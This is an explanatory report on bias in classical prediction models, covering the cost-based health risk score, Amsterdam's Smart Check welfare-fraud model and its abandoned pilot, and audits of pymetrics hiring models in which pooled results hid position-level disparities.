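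Other biases do show up in a test against the label. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the cost score with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. The devices measure the right quantity but are less accurate for black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mostly on white patients. Comparing their readings with true oxygen levels for each group reveals the error. To find the bias in the cost score, someone first has to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

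*Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), the industry's own evaluation, compared 42 models for the Society of Actuaries, using claims data on a million people. It divided each subgroup's average predicted cost by its average actual cost, and treated a ratio of 100% as unbiased. The subgroups were defined by medical condition, age and sex, cost range, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. Judging by the hospital data, a comparison by race would have shown little sign of bias anyway.

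One of the models they tested was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as the product in the 2019 study. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study's figures support that statement, but the reply doesn't address the regulators' objection to using past spending to decide who needs care.

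### What happened when researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. None used race. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores among those held back from training.

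| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending. However, these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the health model was almost as good as the cost model at identifying patients with high avoidable costs. A hospital that switched to the health model would therefore have lost little of the programme's potential savings.

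Doctors did not make up for the flaw in the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, in the same numbers, the figure would have been 18.3%. The researchers interpreted this as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, although the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Using a different label, by picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, would have raised the share to 26.9%, a much larger change than the doctors made.

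After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction comes from a trial on existing data and does not measure a change in who received care. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working towards a version for general use.

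### Later work on the same problem

The hospital figures describe how the score worked more than ten years ago. Later researchers have mostly used the case to study label choice in general. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a national survey, so the gap was not limited to one hospital or product. Among the people with the highest spending, black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker, as measured by emergency visits, nights in hospital and diagnosed conditions.

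The measures of health are also imperfect. A count of chronic conditions, for example, depends partly on access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, the true gap is larger than the one the study found. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a score against several measures of need. They describe an organisation that wanted to find patients with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on everyone would have treated untested patients as healthy, so the organisation trained its model only on people with a test result. It then planned to send home-testing kits to untested patients with high predicted risk.

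Enrolling patients in the programme can also change the label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the released data and found that cost, used as a measure of illness, misclassified patients at substantially different rates depending on whether they were enrolled. One likely reason is that closer supervision leads to more treatment, and so to higher costs for equally ill patients. A developer who later retrains a cost model on these patients could mistake the effect of the programme for greater need.

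*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an organisation with no better label may do better by giving the model less information. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one had higher medical bills last year. The bills help to predict next year's cost, but they may reflect easier access to doctors rather than worse health. In the simplest case, the rule is to leave out an input if, among people with the same values for the other inputs, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

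They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data. Both of their models predicted cost, but one used all 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more black patients and found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues had argued that a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. The test results are compatible with that argument, because removing inputs reduced the harm but did not make cost a good measure of need. With a sound label, however, including race or postcode may improve predictions of who needs help.

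Recent work has tried to make checking for bad labels routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applied a metric called AEquity to 1,024 patients, about 3% of the released data. In the high-risk group, it found a difference between black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when the label was chronic conditions. A hospital could run such a check before collecting a large dataset if it already had an alternative label to compare.

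Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one. The model passes only if the evidence shows that its prediction errors are larger on the forbidden outcome. On university admissions data, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. The cost score would probably have passed with race as the forbidden outcome because it predicted race poorly. Its average percentile was 52 for black patients and 50 for white patients. To catch the score's flaw, a tester would have to name high cost as the forbidden outcome and supply a measure of health as the acceptable one.

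### The access and records that would have exposed it earlier

Obermeyer and colleagues got the scores, inputs, label, and patients' later costs and medical records by working with a hospital that used the product. They had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. The researchers needed only the scores, patients' race and the medical records to compare health across races at equal scores, and they then used the inputs and the label to explain the gap. They did not need query access, because the hospital had already scored thousands of real patients.

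Privacy rules prevented the researchers from publishing the patient records. They released their code and a synthetic dataset instead, which allowed others to test new methods on the case. Outsiders still need the real records to confirm the original figures.

A much shorter record could have alerted people to possible bias before anyone analysed patient data. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advise organisations to record what each model they use should predict, what it actually predicts and how the difference might disadvantage a group. Their examples include the following.

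| Use | Should predict | Actually predicts | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs that extra care can improve | Total cost of care | Hospitals spend less on equally ill black patients |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
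| Scheduling clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |

Filling in the first row would have required no new research, because studies had documented for at least two decades that less was spent on black patients than on others with the same needs. But staff may not know what their software predicts. In an example from Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, a manager says only that a tool predicts "risk", while the developer's promotional material specifies cost over the next year. They also recommend recording how well the model predicts both its actual target and the intended one for each group.

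Hospitals are well placed to demand this information because they buy the tools and hold the medical records. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes a checklist for hospitals to use before purchase and sample contract clauses that require transparency from vendors. Such clauses matter more as the US government narrows its own requirements. Runquist also warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect unequal treatment.

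## Amsterdam's welfare model: fairness tests from training to pilot

The City of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found, but a live pilot in 2023 showed that the model was now wrongly flagging different groups. The city cancelled the project that November. Outsiders later obtained results from each stage, which is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems in use at public bodies.

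### What the city wanted to predict

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

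The city wanted a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep applicants out of debt, because people who receive too much in benefits have to repay the excess. In one internal document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

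The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's welfare model, by comparison, had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

The city took its labels from the results of about 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively, so any prejudice in their judgements could have carried over into the model. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data also left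 out everyone the city had never investigated.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check gave each application a score, and the city flagged those above 0.56. To calculate the score it used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe it as a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

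Here y is the label and E[y] is the predicted probability that it is positive. β₀ is the same starting value for everyone, and each f converts one input, x, into a contribution. The link function g converts probabilities to a scale where contributions can be added, usually the log of the odds.

Training starts with each input's contribution set to zero. The software builds a very small decision tree that uses only the first input to predict the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the result to that input's contribution. It does the same for each remaining input in turn, then repeats the cycle many times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the inputs hardly matters. The trees for each input add up to a single curve, which anyone can plot or use as a lookup table.

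An invented applicant shows how the scoring works. Suppose the starting value is 0, her assets contribute +0.4, her previous benefits −0.3 and her number of addresses +0.3, and the other 12 inputs contribute nothing. The total is 0.4, which converts to a score of 0.60, so the city flags her application. Without the contribution from her addresses, the total would be 0.1 and the score 0.52, and the city would not flag her application. These contributions are a faithful feature attribution because the model calculates the score from their sum.

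The software can also add terms for pairs of inputs, for example when a low income means something different for a person with large savings. Terms for three or more inputs are also possible, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the standard overview of the model does not display them.

This readability need not reduce accuracy much. Nori and colleagues compared models by how often they ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset of 32,561 people's incomes, the explainable boosting machine did so 92.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for XGBoost, a popular model that is much harder to read. On credit card fraud, the figures were 97.5% and 98.1%. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites similar results.

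Anyone reading Smart Check could confirm that it had no curve for nationality and see how much each additional address raised a score. The reporters used the disclosed model to build a hypothetical applicant and see how it would score them. But the address curve doesn't show which groups have many addresses, so to find out whether the model treats groups differently, someone has to run it on real cases and count the results for each group.

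### Four measures of the first model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right. This had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model. The last column is the non-Dutch figure divided by the Dutch one.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
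|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

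Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346 people, 137 of them wrongly. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, 177 of them wrongly. Dividing the share of each group wrongly flagged by that group's false positive rate gives the proportion that did not warrant investigation, which was 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates were therefore about 47% and 60%.

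The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures. It appears biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. This rate is one minus the positive predictive value, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Because the groups' base rates were so far apart, an imperfect model could not have equalised all four measures.

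The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share also requires less data than the false positive rate. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) suggests using it when an organisation knows little about the people it did not flag. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing how many people in each group did not warrant investigation, and an agency that investigates only flagged applications doesn't know this. The false positive share requires only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group.

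The drawback is that equal false positive shares can still leave innocent people with unequal risks of a wrongful flag. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, without any change in each group's base rate. The false positive rate would then be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants count as innocent.

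Meeting a fairness metric doesn't make a model lawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measurements overlap with the legal test for discrimination, despite several Dutch guides on the subject.

### Reweighting the training data

On the city's chosen metric, the first model was most biased against people with a non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city tried to correct only the differences by nationality.

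"Non-Western" is a broad category. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, which covers another of the city's models, uses the national statistics office's definition, which includes Turkey, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. Classifying people by nationality also places the Dutch children of migrants in the Western group.

The city used reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts without changing its label. In the standard version, developers sort the cases by group and label, then calculate how many would fall into each combination if group and label were unrelated. Each case's weight is the expected number for its combination divided by the actual number. The table uses an invented set of 1,000 cases, of which 540 have a positive label.

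| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 324 | 1.08 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 276 | 0.92 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 216 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 184 | 1.15 |

Before reweighting, 50% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases are positive. After reweighting, both figures are 54%. Inputs that mainly distinguish the groups then help less in predicting the label, so a model trained on the weighted cases relies on them less.

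Reweighting equalizes the base rates in the training data, but it doesn't directly control the false positive share, so the city had to test the new model. This time, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

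Other gaps remained or grew. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. One would expect this if the new model flagged fewer doubtful cases among non-Dutch applicants, whose flags were already more reliable, and more among Dutch applicants.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not know this, because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the problem later.

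### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's public description gives April to July. The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model now made more mistakes about the groups it had previously favoured. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also failed at its main task. Investigations went up instead of down, and the share of flags that were justified (the hit rate) barely differed from the caseworkers'.

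Accounts differ on whether caseworkers kept screening applications while the model was in use. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application. This matters because a second opinion on every application is one of the few ways to find cases the model has missed.

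In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The mix of cases in the training data probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases were positive, but only 7% of actual applicants warranted investigation. If the cases were otherwise alike, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance. This may overstate the problem, since 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and the true base rate could be higher. Still, Lighthouse Reports also concludes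 that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

It is less clear why the bias changed direction. The threshold may have contributed, because a model can favour one group among borderline cases and another among high-scoring ones. But a table of counts at one threshold can't show what would have happened at another.

Chance may also have played a part, and Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% figure without a margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is a 22% difference, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would fall to about 4%.

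The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot. The test covered applications from the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. The City of Amsterdam had warned in its handbook that the pandemic had made older data less useful for prediction.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city seems to have judged the new model on the same applications that had revealed the bias in the old one, and a correction that developers choose because it works on one set of cases often works less well on new ones. Alternatively, the staff who decided which flags were right may have applied a different standard once applicants faced real consequences.

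None of these explanations for the reversal has been proven. Testing them would require individual records: scores from both versions of the model for the pilot applications, results at several thresholds, and second opinions on the labels.

### The public register and the outside audit

In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use or are developing. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data the model used, the impact assessments the city carried out and the checks staff would make. One employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

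The city also states in the entry that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both statements. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, and its status is "Out of use", but it still includes both statements and omits the pilot's results. A citizen who relied on the register would not learn why the city abandoned the model.

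Registers have similar weaknesses elsewhere. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a review of how that city handles algorithms, found that officials mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks they had identified. It recommended improving the register.

The public knows far more about Smart Check because of an independent audit by Lighthouse Reports. Its reporters filed a public records request in January 2023. The city quickly gave them documents and code, and eventually several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed their own tests. The city ran these on its computers and returned only totals.

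They received tables of correct and incorrect flags for eight characteristics: gender, being under 30, 40 or 50, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The tables covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting. These tables were enough to recalculate every metric in this section and to find the effect on parents.

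The method required the reporters to trust that the city was returning true figures, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. Tables for one characteristic at a time also can't show how the model treated combined groups such as migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of gap before the pilot.

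More seriously, the city could not reproduce some of its own results. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings stayed the same, but better records of the cases and versions used in each test would have prevented much of this problem.

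Lighthouse Reports found the process slow but thinks that remote testing could become a template for auditing public-sector systems without exposing personal data. (A later section describes an experiment on how much access auditors need.)

### Would explanations have exposed the bias?

The city's analysts could read every curve in Smart Check, but they discovered its bias by counting outcomes. Explanations of individual flags might not have helped caseworkers notice it either. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice bias in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 350 people online, who saw a model's prediction and then predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time.

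The researchers deliberately made the model biased. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which served as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, much like the contributions in an explainable boosting machine.

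Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender affecting the prediction, but not when it showed a women's college affecting it. In both cases, those who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who did not. The researchers suggest that an explanation can help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

The researchers then told participants that the model approved women at a much lower rate than men. Some of those who had seen the university also learned which colleges were mostly for women, while others got only a general warning about proxies. This information, combined with explanations, raised awareness of the unfairness among participants who saw the university and led them to approve more women. Without explanations, telling them about both the bias and the colleges raised their awareness but did not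 make their decisions significantly fairer.

Smart Check's inputs included no protected characteristics, so it resembled the version with universities. A caseworker reading that "number of addresses" had raised a score would have had no particular reason to think of nationality. On this evidence, explanations are more likely to help if staff also know how the model's results differ between groups, which someone has to measure first. However, the participants were not trained caseworkers, and the city had planned to train its staff not to rely too much on the model.

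Other experiments give mixed results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports on trials with 3,800 participants. People who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) found that the best style of explanation may depend on whether the unfairness affects the whole model or only certain cases. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, explanations about fairness slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce their tendency to defer to the AI.

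### The human process and the dispute over cancellation

While developing Smart Check, the city ran the same kind of bias test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. The model showed the same pattern in the pilot, so when the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to a process with similar biases.

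Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this hard to accept. He told the reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the old process has its own biases. De Koning wanted about another year to test and improve the model, although he conceded the city could not definitely say it wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink thought he could not have justified continuing after a pilot that revealed enormous bias.

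The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agrees that the caseworkers' process is also discriminatory and says the council has always said so.

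De Zwart has a more fundamental objection, which a better pilot would not have answered. He acknowledges that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but believes it is wrong to judge citizens by data about past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and that the city's many procedures had obscured political questions such as what kinds of profiling are justified.

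The city has since proposed a way to learn more about bias in its human process. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. He described a rule requiring a second person to check every decision, and announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Unlike Smart Check's training data, random checks can show how often people in each group have problems with their benefits, including problems a caseworker would not have suspected.

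Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but it has not given up algorithms altogether. The city executive described doing so as neither possible nor desirable in a letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025 the city has used the *Discharge advice tool*, listed in the Algorithm Register, to identify requests for local tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. De Zwart had suggested going further with an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

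## The pymetrics hiring tests: how pooled results hid disparities

Pymetrics screens job applicants for large employers using hundreds of models, so the result of a fairness test depends on whether the tester pools all the positions or examines each one separately. Black and white applicants passed at similar rates in pymetrics' pooled results, but when independent researchers examined positions separately, about one in ten of those they could test had a gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines.

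### How pymetrics scores applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, and the models use the results instead of names or CVs. In one game, applicants pop balloons as a measure of risk tolerance. Others aim to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and altruism. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for any other position she applies for within 330 days.

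Pymetrics normally builds a model for one role at one employer, though some positions share a model. The employer asks at least 50 current employees in the role, usually high performers, to play the games. Pymetrics then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of other players in its database. An applicant's score therefore reflects how closely her play resembles that of those employees. If most of them come from one group, the model may learn habits of play common in that group but unrelated to the job.

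In a document on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) promises to debias every algorithm before release. It uses a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. Its data scientists search for a set of inputs that predicts well and produces small gaps between groups. They may release a model only if the lowest group pass rate is at least 80% of the highest.

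The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score too low to be recommended. Employers can still consider these applications, but are unlikely to because they receive an average of 2,404 per position.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, but tolerates moderate gaps. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

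r = s_group / s_top

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. The gap must also be statistically significant, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, check with this formula:

z = (s_top − s_group) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_top + 1/n_group)]

Here n is the number of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the true rates were equal, a gap with a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

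Suppose 10 of 20 white applicants and 6 of 20 black applicants are recommended for a position. The ratio is 0.6, but z is only 1.3, so chance could easily explain the gap. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so the ratio is needed to show whether the gap is large.

### Three examinations of the same vendor

Pymetrics tested its own models and pooled the results. The auditing firm BABL AI checked the work, and the pooled results appear in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023). Academics inspected the company's code in 2020 and published their audit as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). Bommasani and colleagues later analysed the company's recommendations.

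| Examination | Access | What it compared | Result for black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABL AI | Pymetrics' calculations, staff, documents and samples of test data | Applicants to many employers, pooled | Impact ratio of 0.915 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Source code, seven completed model files and one full set of data | Groups of past players, before a model's release | Code correctly applied the four-fifths rule |
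| Bommasani and colleagues | Scores and game results for 4.2 million applications | Applicants to each position | Adverse impact in 82 of 772 positions |

BABL AI's audit covered the models that employers with a New York presence used in 2022. Pymetrics paid for the audit to comply with a New York City law that requires bias audits. The models recommended 50.7% of black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants, and BABL AI gave the company a passing result.

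Wilson and colleagues had much deeper access. They confirmed that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on current employees, but failed. A data scientist could still have uploaded a model without testing it, so pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors also found that missing game results were more common in some groups than others, but different ways of filling the gaps barely changed the fairness results.

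Pymetrics funded this audit through a grant to Northeastern University, paid before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, which says they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to examine combined groups such as black women. They also did not check how pymetrics retested models after release.

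That last omission matters because applicants may play the games differently from the reference group. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk but thought retesting on applicants was a reasonable safeguard. The later results suggest that retesting missed many failing models or caught them only after those models had been used to screen applicants.

### Results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues studied applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They first pooled the data, as pymetrics had done. The models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

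They then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis for black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. But with hundreds of tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

This method ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.05/772 for the smallest p-value, ten times that (about 0.0006) for the tenth smallest, and so on. The researchers find the largest p-value that is within its limit and treat that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results they accept should be false alarms. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse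 impact on black applicants.

The corrected figure is better for judging the vendor as a whole, but the uncorrected one may still matter to a regulator, who might investigate one employer over one position.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from black applicants, or 25.87% of all the applications black applicants submitted. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, describes the 25.87% as a share of applicants, but the share of black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was higher, at 30.7%. If the models had recommended black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

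Asian applicants faced adverse impact in a smaller share of positions (5.3%) but submitted far more applications. Closing the gaps in those positions would have added 29,320 recommendations. Black women, whom the 2021 audit had not examined as a group, sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on their group.

### How pooling hides a gap

An invented example with two jobs shows how this can happen.

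| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

Although the pooled rates are equal, the model for job 2 recommends black applicants half as often as white applicants, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.3). The model for job 1 also fails the four-fifths rule, but against white applicants, whose impact ratio is 0.63. The high pass rate for black applicants in job 1 does not help a black applicant rejected for job 2, who may never have applied for job 1.

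Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a similar example of warehouse and finance jobs in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*), and says it is roughly the pattern they found. But reversals as strong as the one in job 1 were rare. After correction, only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so much of the pooling effect probably came from averaging positions that had large gaps with many that had small ones.

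Pooling can also hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose the test for one job recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants, and the test for another recommends 40% and 30%. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If white applicants split evenly between the jobs but nine in ten black applicants apply for the first, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio is higher only because most black applicants applied for the job whose test recommends more people.

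Pooling only similar jobs can still hide disparities. Across computing and mathematical positions, the combined ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold. Yet 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction, and eight still did afterward. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling results from different employers is a misreading of the EEOC's guidance, which regulators wrote to identify discrimination by a single employer. They recommend that auditors report results for each position.

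### Rejection by every employer

Employers that use the same vendor may also reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant gets no recommendation for any position she applied to.

An audit of one employer can't detect whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose 100 people apply to two employers, each of which rejects half of them. Both employers will reject about 25 of the same people if their decisions are unrelated, and the same 50 if they share a model and a cut-off. Each employer's own records will show 50 rejections either way, and the impact ratios may be identical too. To see the difference, an auditor has to follow individuals across employers, which the vendor's records make possible.

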